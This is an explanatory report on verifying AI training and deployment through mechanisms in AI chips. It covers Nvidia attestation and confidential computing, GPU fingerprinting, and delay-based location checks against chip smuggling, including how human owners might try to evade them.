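# Verifying AI training and deployment with mechanisms built into AI chips, and testing those mechanisms before use

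## What an AI chip could be asked to prove

Hardware-based verification of AI uses the chips that AI runs on to check what a company or country is doing with them. An outsider might want to know where a chip is, how much computing it has done or what kind of work it ran. The owner might agree to reveal that much while keeping its models and data private. Some techniques use features that chip makers already build in, and others exist only as designs.

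An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best-known kind. Operators mount several chips in a server and link many servers into a cluster over a fast network, so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Training creates a model. The chips process a huge body of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adjusts an existing model. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

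These jobs look much alike from outside the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that satellite images reveal roughly how large a data centre is, but that the same hardware can serve many different purposes. Anyone who wants to know more must take the owner's word or find a way to check it. In the literature, the prover is the party that runs the chips and makes a claim about them, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Two states with an agreement may each be both prover and verifier. The same roles apply to a developer and its regulator, or a cloud company and its customer.

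### Why the chips

AI needs data, algorithms and computing hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and nobody can convincingly show that they have not kept a copy. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place and used by only one owner at a time. AI chips also come from a very narrow supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that cutting-edge chips require, the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates the manufacture of those chips, and Nvidia leads in their design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule about them therefore need not cover the chips in phones, cars and washing machines.

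The argument has weaknesses. The most powerful gaming GPUs are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a rule that exempts them leaves a gap. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware each year. Harack and colleagues also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to spread training over many small sites with little loss, which would bring small data centres into scope as well as giant ones. Large technology companies increasingly design their own chips, so a feature that only Nvidia adopted would cover a shrinking share of the world's computing.

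Counting chips is only a start. Almost any AI chip can run almost any AI job, so even a verifier with a perfect inventory would not know what the chips had been used for.

### Claims, and who would want them

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can support or dispute with evidence and arguments. Four examples cover most of the claims that governments and customers would like the owner of AI chips to make.

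| Claim | Who would want it | Purpose | What the evidence must rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chip is in Malaysia | An export authority | To catch resale to a country that the export rules exclude | Another machine answering in the chip's place |
| This cluster did fewer than 10^26 operations | A domestic regulator | To know whether a training run crossed a reporting threshold | Work on chips that the owner left out of the count |
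| This cluster ran only inference | A rival state | To know that the other side is keeping to a limit on training | Training disguised as inference, or hidden among it |
| This cluster served only this model | A customer | To know that it gets the model it pays for | A cheaper or altered model behind the same name |

The export authority has the most immediate need. Once chips have left the country, US officials have no reliable way to find out who holds them, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine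 the export controls significantly, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

The 10^26-operation threshold comes from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required American developers to report any model trained with more computing than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remains a convenient example. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months to reach the threshold.

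A rival state asks for proof that a cluster ran only inference, which is harder because the prover has to account for everything the cluster did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into two checks: that the declared uses of chips were as described, and that there were no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. A chip can help a good deal with checking declared uses and with the accounting in known data centres, but it can't provide information about another chip that nobody knows about.

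A customer whose work runs on someone else's machines sees only the result. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private numbers that went into it, and the customer doesn't have to trust the hardware. Checking such a proof takes far less computation than producing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that it takes close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), the step that yields one fragment of text. The best system it reports for whole passages handles 86 to 174 fragments a minute on one machine. For fine-tuning, the proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step it certifies. A signed statement from a chip takes almost no computation by comparison, but whoever relies on it has to trust the chip and its maker.

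### Keys, signatures and hashes

A chip's statement reaches the verifier through the prover's network, so the verifier needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed or faked it. The chip can use a pair of cryptographic keys, which are long numbers. The private key stays inside the chip, and the public key is available to anyone. The chip computes a digital signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the private key, or work out the private key from the public one.

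A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A common method turns any file, whether one sentence or a model of several terabytes, into a string of 64 characters. Changing one weight in the model produces a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the model from the string or create a second file with the same string.

Suppose that chip 4071 runs at full speed on 12 March and its meter records 150 trillion clock cycles. The chip produces a record with its number, the date, the cycle count and the hash of the model it loaded, which begins 9f3c. It signs the record, and the operator forwards the record and signature to a regulator. If the operator changes 150 trillion to 15 trillion on the way, the signature no longer matches the record. In June the regulator asks to test the model in a secure facility. The operator brings a file and the regulator hashes it. If the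 result differs from the recorded hash by even one character, the file is the wrong one. A hash handed over in advance like this is called a commitment. The regulator can use it to detect a substituted model in June, even though the operator revealed nothing about the model in March. An operator can also commit to thousands of items and let the verifier choose a few to be revealed, so that a small disclosure provides evidence about a large body of data.

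The signature proves only that the holder of the private key signed this exact record. If the meter miscounted, or if tampered software fed the chip the wrong hash, the signature on the false record will still be valid. Verifiers therefore also want attestation, a signed statement about the chip's identity and the software it is running. They also need assurance that the owner has not extracted the key, because an owner who loads it onto another machine can make that machine pass for the chip.

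### Reporting, enforcing, and where the mechanism sits

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function secured in AI hardware or its firmware (the low-level software that operates a device) that reports on or limits how the owner uses the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues include network cards and switches as well as chips, and note that some mechanisms may need only a software update. Other writers use the terms "on-chip governance" or "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (FlexHEG), which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as overlapping names for similar ideas. Similar mechanisms already stop iPhones from installing unauthorised applications and let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. A less reputable example is the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which contained a back door that let officials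 read private data.

Reporting and enforcement are separate functions, though one device could do both. A chip reports when it returns a signed meter reading, and enforces when it slows down because the reading has reached a limit. Offline licensing is a form of enforcement. The chip needs a digital licence that its own work gradually uses up, and it slows down or stops when the licence runs out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building such a control into chips as a defence against theft and diversion. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some of its processors, which is a commercial precedent.

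An owner who accepts reporting gives up some secrecy. Enforcement can let someone else shut off the owner's chips, and a false alarm can halt an expensive training run. Baker and colleagues therefore advise caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of them. Harack and colleagues add that the licence system need not belong to the verifier, since the prover could run it while the verifier watches.

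Designers can also choose where to place the verification mechanism. A function on the chip is closest to the work and can give the most detailed evidence, but the chip's manufacturer has to build it in, and no known method lets a distrustful state inspect a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a guarantee processor, a separate security processor on the same device as the AI chip, to make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. Other devices can monitor the chip from outside. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system of this kind that inspectors could in principle assemble from off-the-shelf parts and fit to existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually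 Trusted Processors* (2026) describes collecting evidence still further from the chip, at the link between the data centre and the outside world.

### From voluntary proof to export control

The idea began as a way for honest developers to show their honesty. Brundage and colleagues wrote for companies whose published ethics principles had met with growing scepticism. Three of the paper's ten recommendations concerned hardware: adding security features to AI accelerators, having at least one laboratory measure in detail the computing used for a single project, and giving academics more computing power so that outsiders could test the industry's claims.

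Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a scheme for checking a developer who might cheat. Chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training, the developer keeps a transcript of the run, and inspectors examine a sample of chips to check whether the snapshots match the transcript. Shavit also calculated how many inspectors a given stock of chips would need. Today's chips lack the snapshot feature, so Harack and colleagues call it speculative, but they also name the scheme as the main inspiration for much of their work.

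The US government then took an interest in the subject as part of its export policy. In October 2023 the Commerce Department invited proposals for hardware that would limit the training of large models, and indicated that it might exempt such chips from its controls. Two reports followed in January 2024. A RAND Corporation working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed offline licensing and a "fixed set", a group of chips that communicate at full speed only with one another. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date. They estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. American legislators have since proposed location checks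 in the Chip Security Act.

### Three kinds of adversary

How secure a mechanism needs to be depends on who is trying to get round it. In computer security, anyone who tries to do so is called an adversary, and this can be a company dodging a regulation. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, adversaries spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

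An owner might claim that a given 2,400 chips are in Malaysia. If the owner is a large cloud company with a reputation and many future orders to protect, the realistic worries are poor records and a dishonest employee. Signed replies from security features already on the chips would probably be enough to verify the claim in that case.

A covert adversary might open some of the chips and try to copy their keys. Signed replies alone are then no longer adequate, but the verifier still does not need an unbreakable chip. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves lasting traces, could suffice where inspectors can visit occasionally. If the owner has sent away 240 of the 2,400 chips and an inspector picks 30 at random, the chance that all 30 are still in place and intact is about 4%. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* states the general condition, from the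 cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, that cheating is deterred when the probability of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. An owner who would gain $10 million from the diversion and lose $50 million of future business should be deterred once the chance of detection exceeds 20%.

This calculation does not hold for the smuggler in the Malaysian case. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars to set up and has no future business to lose, and this one's chips were in place when the inspectors came. Once the chips are in China, their holder is openly adversarial, and evidence of tampering is of little use to an authority that cannot send anyone to look at it. At best, the authority would know that the chips had stopped reporting. Adequate protection now means hardware that withstands a determined attack in a well-equipped laboratory, probably combined with enforcement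 that stops a chip from working without a fresh licence. Today's products fall well short of that. Nvidia did not design the security features of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

Published assessments often don't consider whether the operator might cheat. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews twenty mechanisms for governing inference and finds commercially available foundations for fifteen of them, but notes that this result assumes an operator who follows procedures and returns honest data. It adds that most of the literature on governing inference makes the same assumption without stating it. The paper therefore rates every mechanism again against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of resources with four positions (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner).

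## Establishing which chip is answering

Attestation is the usual way to check which chip signed a record and what firmware it was running. The details differ between chipmakers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) give the fullest outside account for Nvidia's chips in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They reconstructed the procedure on an H100, largely by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip.

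### Attestation step by step

The procedure begins in the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses in each chip's silicon. Only a security processor inside the GPU appears able to read the key. This key is the root of trust, because everything else the chip signs depends on it. An operator can't give a chip a new identity by editing software, and a counterfeit has no key that Nvidia has certified. The fuses don't protect against someone who kept a copy of the key at the factory or later extracts it from the silicon.

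In secure boot, the chip starts from code in read-only memory, which checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. The check repeats through several small processors until the whole GPU is running. This stops operators from loading their own firmware, such as a version that reports a tenth of the true usage, but flawed firmware signed by Nvidia will still load.

Secure boot takes place inside the chip, where outsiders cannot see the result. The chip therefore also measures its firmware by hashing each component and setting. An H100's report holds 64 of these measurements. The chip combines its fused secret with some of them to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. This prevents an operator from concealing which firmware version the chip loaded. But the hashes are taken at start-up, so they do not reveal whether someone later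 exploits a flaw in the running firmware.

An operator could save a good report on Monday, change the firmware, and hand the report over on Friday. To prevent this, the verifier sends a long random number that it has never used before, and the chip includes the number in the report before signing it. A saved report would contain the wrong number. The right number means that someone with the key signed the report after the verifier sent the number. The operator could still forward the number to a genuine chip in another building and send back its report, so location checks also time the reply.

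The verifier must next establish that the attestation key belongs to a real Nvidia chip. It does this by following a chain of five certificates. The chip's fused key signs the certificate for the attestation key, an Nvidia provisioning authority signs the one for the fused key, and the chain continues through a certificate for the chip model to Nvidia's root certificate. Some of these certificates come from the driver on the machine being examined, so the verifier substitutes its own copy of the root. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. These checks expose invented identities, but they catch a stolen key only after someone has reported the theft.

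Finally, the verifier reads the driver and firmware versions the chip reports, downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct hashes for those versions, and compares them with the chip's hashes. The chip fails the check if the hashes differ. A match means that the chip loaded an official Nvidia release, but the verifier still has to trust that the release counts cycles correctly.

### Confidential computing on Nvidia chips

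Nvidia built this procedure for confidential computing, a feature it introduced with the H100's Hopper generation. The feature extends a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator cannot access, from the CPU to the GPU. A customer rents a confidential virtual machine, an isolated share of a server. The server's CPU, which must be an Intel or AMD model with the necessary features, encrypts the virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on keys and encrypt the data that passes between them, and a firewall keeps the server's operator out of the GPU's memory.

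Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every address in the H100's control registers, which hold its settings. With the feature off, 7.94% of the addresses returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 addresses) when it was on. Nvidia has not published what those 1,042 addresses are for. Sources disagree on whether newer chips also encrypt the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists this as a feature of the B100, from the Blackwell generation after Hopper, while Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe memory protected only by the firewall.

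The customer runs attestation before sending anything secret. The GPU's report covers its firmware, settings and driver, but does not identify the model or the training code. Evidence about that software has to come from the CPU's measurement of the virtual machine. Nvidia's attestation service checks the GPU's report and the CPU's measurement together, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

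Confidential computing is designed mainly to protect a customer from the company that runs the server. Regulators would use the feature to check a developer, and a developer with its own data centre is both customer and operator.

### Many chips at once

Policy papers from 2024 describe confidential computing as a single-chip technology, and this limit made it poorly suited to training runs that use thousands of chips. Nvidia first addressed the problem on Hopper servers by assigning all eight GPUs and the switches between them to one customer. In this mode, Nvidia left the links between the GPUs unencrypted to preserve speed. As late as August 2025, release notes from Nvidia (2025) listed confidential computing on the Blackwell B200 only for single-chip use.

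Servers with B200 or B300 chips now support confidential groups of up to eight GPUs with encrypted links. Yin and Wang divided a B300 server between two customers, with two GPUs each, and neither could see the other's chips. In another test they started two groups of four, and all the GPUs passed attestation. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the feature for a whole rack, the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72. The rack was due from Nvidia's partners in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

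Attesting each chip in a group is easier than attesting the group as a whole. On the B300, host software controls the switches and decides where traffic between GPUs can go. Yin and Wang found that a customer cannot attest that software or the routes it sets. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, listed the related problem of binding the separate parts of a rack into one trusted system, so that nobody can swap a part or relay another part's answers. They also reported gaps in standards. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, called the existing tools a patchwork and argued that governments cannot mandate them until precise standards exist.

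The 30,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10^26-operation training run would form 3,750 groups of eight. A verifier would need evidence about both the chips and the network joining those groups.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing barely slows a GPU's calculations. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. The delay comes when data or commands pass between the CPU and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that each command to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer with confidential computing on. One widely used program for running language models issued about 185 commands per step of text generation, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 and cut the program's output by a third.

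Much of this loss is avoidable, because software can bundle the commands together. The published figures for inference therefore vary with the set-up:

| Test | Chips | Loss of inference speed |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, stock settings | B200 | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | B200 | about 1–3% |
| Yin and Wang, before tuning | B300 | 13–27% |
| Nvidia | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |

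All three sets of measurements come from companies that work on confidential computing, but they all show that the overhead for inference can be small. For training, Asad and Grunseid measured a larger performance loss of 10 to 13% on eight B200s, all of it from encrypting the traffic between chips. If the same loss held across a large cluster, a 100-day training run would take at least ten days longer. Neither they nor Yin and Wang measured traffic between servers, which a run on a large cluster would also need.

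### What the manufacturer controls

Nvidia has a part in almost every step of attestation. It certifies the keys, signs the firmware, runs the service that lists revoked certificates and publishes the correct hashes. A corrupt insider, or Nvidia itself under secret government orders, might certify a key that belongs to no chip or sign firmware that under-reports usage, and either would pass attestation. An American export authority may accept that risk, but China would have much less reason to. Some researchers conclude that rival states should not rely on a shared chip at all.

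Outsiders can't easily check the firmware either. Nvidia has published the source code of some drivers and attestation tools, but most of the confidential-computing system remains closed. Gu and colleagues had to use patents and intercepted messages to work out what the security processors do. They found that an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents named different processors as the one performing attestation. They still found weaknesses, such as unencrypted details of the commands passing between CPU and GPU, and reported them to Nvidia.

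Open designs would remove part of this dependence. Anyone can read the designs of the roots of trust OpenTitan, which Google helped start, and Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started together. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that James Petrie and co-authors recommend designs of this kind for their proposed guarantee processor. Two states that distrust each other could search the same files for flaws and back doors. Several chip makers could also adopt one design, so verifiers would have fewer systems to study. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) adds in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that a root of trust should be as small and simple as possible, because hardware flaws are hard to patch. Reviewers can also realistically read a small design from end to end.

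Reading an open chip design can't show that the factory followed it, and somebody must still install the keys and sign the certificates.

### When someone copies the key

Attestation requires the chip to hold a secret private key, whereas secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Ruiloba Portilla points out that anyone who obtains the private key can forge attestations. Suppose the owner of chip 4071 extracts its key and installs it on a cheap computer. That computer can accept a fresh challenge, fill in the correct hashes and sign the result, and every check will pass because the certificates are genuine.

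The owner can then ship the real chip abroad while the computer with the extracted key keeps answering from Malaysia. That computer can also sign any meter reading, or name any model as the one that ran. The claims about location, usage and workload all fail because they depend on the same key. Each chip has its own key, so extracting one compromises only that chip. But someone who stole the key Nvidia uses to certify chips could certify any number of chips that don't exist.

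Researchers have published physical attacks on commercial trusted execution environments. Intel and AMD have replied that their products do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the latest research does not change Intel's position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason.

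Nvidia promises somewhat more. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say the feature should resist basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connections between components, but they treat sophisticated ones as out of scope. The feature also depends on an Intel or AMD CPU, and Gu and colleagues warn that a breach of the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. These limits may be acceptable to a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, but they are more serious when the suspected party keeps the chips in its own building. This is why there is interest in enclosures that destroy the key when someone opens them, and in ways of recognising a chip without a stored key.

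### Recognising a chip by its physical traits

Chips of the same model differ slightly because no manufacturing process is perfectly uniform. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used small speed differences within graphics processors to tell apart otherwise identical devices that visited a website. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) applies the idea to data-centre chips.

The method identifies a GPU by the order in which its many parallel processing units reach a shared counter. In each round, one thread (a single stream of instructions) from each unit waits for a short delay, then tries to read the counter and raise it by one. The numbers the threads read show the order in which they arrived, which depends partly on tiny physical differences. The list of numbers from many rounds serves as the fingerprint. A random number, the seed, determines which threads take part and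 how long they wait.

Before the chip is sold, a trusted party runs the race with many seeds and stores the results. Later, the verifier picks one of those seeds and compares the chip's new result with the stored one. Each seed is used for only one check, so an owner gains nothing by saving old results. Weekly checks over five years would use 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the researchers' test, recording the results before sale would take about 100 minutes per chip.

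Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud service and ran two seeds ten times each on every chip, 480 runs in all. They used eight of each ten runs to register the chip and the other two as later checks. The closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right chip in 98.8% of cases. When they took the better match from two runs, the figure rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

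The result is promising, but the test was very small. Among thousands of chips, some would probably have much more similar fingerprints. The test also asked which of 24 registered chips had answered, whereas an export authority has to reject unregistered decoys. That requires a cut-off for how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match, which is harder to set because the same chip occasionally gave quite different fingerprints from one run to the next. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

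Tee and Happel also don't know whether an owner could simulate a chip, or run the race faster than expected. Speed matters if the verifier also uses the reply time to judge how far away the chip is. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who shortened it by 1% would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel more than 4,000 km and back. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting functions and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had learned to imitate the known ones could still be tested with an unfamiliar one.

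## Checking where a chip is

Delay-based location measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay shows the farthest away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Brass and Aarne (2024) judged this method the most promising way to check where exported AI chips are.

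### Timing a signed reply

The verifier needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. As in attestation, the fresh number rules out a reply prepared in advance. Resetting the chip's own clock doesn't change the measured time, because the measurement uses only the landmark's clock.

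The chip's distance from the landmark, d, then has an upper limit:

d ≤ v(t − p)/2

Here t is the round-trip time, p is the shortest time the chip could take to sign the number, and v is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, and the verifier cautiously sets p to zero. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 500 km away. Using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, raises the limit to 750 km. The nearest point of mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so both limits rule out the chip being there. Even at the vacuum speed, a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

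A larger p gives a tighter limit. If signing takes at least 1 millisecond, the fibre limit falls from 500 km to 400 km. But the verifier has to be sure that signing can't be done faster, because an owner who could sign in a tenth of the time could keep the chip up to 90 km outside the 400 km limit.

The choice of v matters more. Glass slows light by about a third, while radio waves and laser beams cross air or space at almost full speed. An owner with a fast radio or satellite link could keep a chip outside the 500 km circle and still have it answer within 5 milliseconds. Brass and Aarne doubt that this would be easy, because switching between fibre and radio at each end takes time. Still, only the speed of light in a vacuum gives a limit that holds whatever equipment the owner uses.

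The owner can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, but this can only make the chip seem farther away. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur took 40 milliseconds to answer Singapore, it could, at fibre speed, be anywhere within 4,000 km, which includes much of China. An export authority can accept this limitation as long as the owner has to prove where the chip is, because a fast reply is enough to clear the chip and a slow one leaves the question open. Tampering with the network can't make a chip in Shanghai produce the 5-millisecond reply, but a machine near Singapore with a copy of the chip's key could produce it, which is why Tee and Happel want to replace keys with fingerprints.

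Some honest owners also fail the check under the strict limit. Brass and Aarne worked through two cases using real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. The table adds the vacuum-speed limits for the same measurements, and the Singapore example.

| Chip and landmark | Round trip | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Is mainland China excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Singapore, landmark in Singapore | 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes, at both speeds |
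| Tokyo, landmark in Osaka | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km | Only at fibre speed |
| Shanghai, landmark in Osaka | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km | No |

China's nearest border is about 960 km from Osaka, just beyond the fibre limit, so the chip in Tokyo passes the test. At vacuum speed the circle includes part of north-eastern China, and the chip fails even though it is where it should be. After trying the vacuum speed on real measurements, Brass and Aarne expected such failures to be common, perhaps in more than half of cases. Adding a second landmark, in Tokyo, would let this chip pass.

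### Several landmarks on an untidy internet

Each landmark's timing places the chip inside a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Based on the 5-millisecond reply to Singapore, the chip could be in Singapore, much of Malaysia or part of Indonesia. If the same chip replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 1 millisecond, it is within about 100 km of that city at fibre speed, which rules out Singapore.

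Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because internet traffic rarely follows the shortest route. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long on average as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul.

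Congestion is easier to handle than a permanent detour. It comes and goes and can only add time, so the landmark can send a series of pings (short messages that it times) and keep the fastest result. A later implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests sending about 20 pings in a row and repeating this over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious. Repetition doesn't remove the delay from a permanent detour, so the verifier also needs landmarks with direct connections to the networks that chip owners use.

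Calibration can shrink the circles further. The landmarks ping one another across known distances to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. The implementation plan adopts a method from Sheng and colleagues (2024), which draws a curve above about 95% of the observed distances. The resulting circles are much smaller, but they depend on typical internet delays, so physics no longer guarantees that the chip is inside them. An owner could lease dark fibre, a private optical line free of other traffic, and answer faster than the calibration predicts, making the chip seem nearer than it is. Brass and Aarne estimate that such a line costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which is small compared with the price of a cluster.

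If a system calculates a single most likely position, an owner can also shift that position by delaying the replies to some landmarks more than others. Brass and Aarne cite experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which added delay moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Overlapping circles drawn with the strict limit resist this because extra delay only makes them larger.

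The landmarks need protection too. According to research that Brass and Aarne cite, someone who controlled a third of them could shift a chip's apparent location by about 700 km. That is a reason to place landmarks outside the countries under suspicion, even though nearby landmarks give the best measurements.

A GPU usually can't exchange messages with the landmark directly, so the server's CPU relays them. The reply that the landmark times must therefore carry the GPU's signature. If the landmark checked the signature once and then timed replies from the CPU, it would locate the CPU, while the GPU might be in another country.

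### Is 50 miles realistic?

Supporters of location checks sometimes say the checks are accurate to about 50 miles (80 km), which is close to the best published results. The implementation plan cites two studies. Kohls and Diaz (2022) achieved a median error under 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 computers, and Sheng and colleagues achieved a similar result in the United States with 450 landmarks. Brass and Aarne mention newer methods with a median error under 10 km where landmarks are very well placed.

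So 50 miles is a fair description of the typical error in a well-connected region with many landmarks, but it isn't a guarantee, because a median error of 80 km means half of the estimates are off by more. To prove that a chip is within 80 km, a landmark would need a reply within 0.8 milliseconds at fibre speed, or 0.53 milliseconds at vacuum speed. That time has to include the signing unless the verifier can safely subtract it. Only a landmark in or near the same city might get a reply that fast. Europe and the United States also have unusually dense networks, whereas much of the suspected smuggling passes through South-East Asia. The figure needs to be tested there, on AI chips, with an owner who is trying to cheat.

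Most export questions don't require this precision. An error of several hundred kilometres is still small enough to distinguish a chip in Kuala Lumpur from one in China. Locations near borders are harder to check. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave. To exclude Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive replies within 1 millisecond, and ordinary delays would then cause many chips that really are in the city to fail. With an allowance of 3 milliseconds, the circle has a radius of 300 km and Kaliningrad is well inside it. The implementation plan recommends a denser network of landmarks in such places, and names Taiwan and South Korea as priorities. Some sites would probably still need another kind of check.

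### Chips that don't answer

Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning that their machines have no connection to outside networks, so a landmark can't reach the chips to time their responses. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits for these sites.

A chip in a crate can't answer either, and American officials have used hidden trackers for this stage of the journey. According to a report on I-Connect007, people in the server industry told reporters that some Dell and Super Micro shipments had trackers hidden in the packaging, and that in one case in 2024 the trackers were inside the servers. Dell said it was unaware of any such government programme. These trackers follow the box, so they are useful only until somebody finds them or unpacks the chips.

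The most obvious way to defeat a location check is to keep the smuggled chip disconnected from the landmarks. The chip can still train models over a private network inside the building. The authority gets no response, but that could also mean that the chip has failed, is in storage or has a new owner. Under the implementation plan, owners would therefore have to report resales and retirements, so that the authority can tell which missing responses are unexplained. Brass and Aarne would add a central registry of who bought each chip and where it should be.

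In the Malaysian case described earlier, 2,400 chips left for China after inspectors had seen them. With a registry and regular pings, the authority would have noticed that the chips had all stopped responding at the same time, and would have known which reseller and buyer to investigate. It would not have recovered the chips, but the reseller might have found it harder to place its next order. This is probably the main value of location checks against smugglers who have no reputation to lose. Making the smuggled chips less useful would require built-in enforcement, which the implementation plan advises against until the checks have proved accurate and secure.

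### Satellites, inspectors and sworn statements

Satellite positioning is an alternative. A GPS receiver can find its position to within a few metres, but it would be in the owner's building, where the owner can feed it false signals. Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration of this that cost about $200. Data-centre walls and equipment also tend to block the real signals, and most AI chips have no antenna.

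Detectors are getting better at recognising false GPS signals. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has built a portable one that works even when the false signals are exactly as strong as the real ones, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks* (2026). The laboratory designed it for lorries and their cargo, where driver and owner both want an accurate location. But in a suspect's data centre, the suspect would also control the detector. Europe's Galileo satellites now offer signals that a receiver can authenticate, and the implementation plan suggests these as a supplement for cooperative owners near borders.

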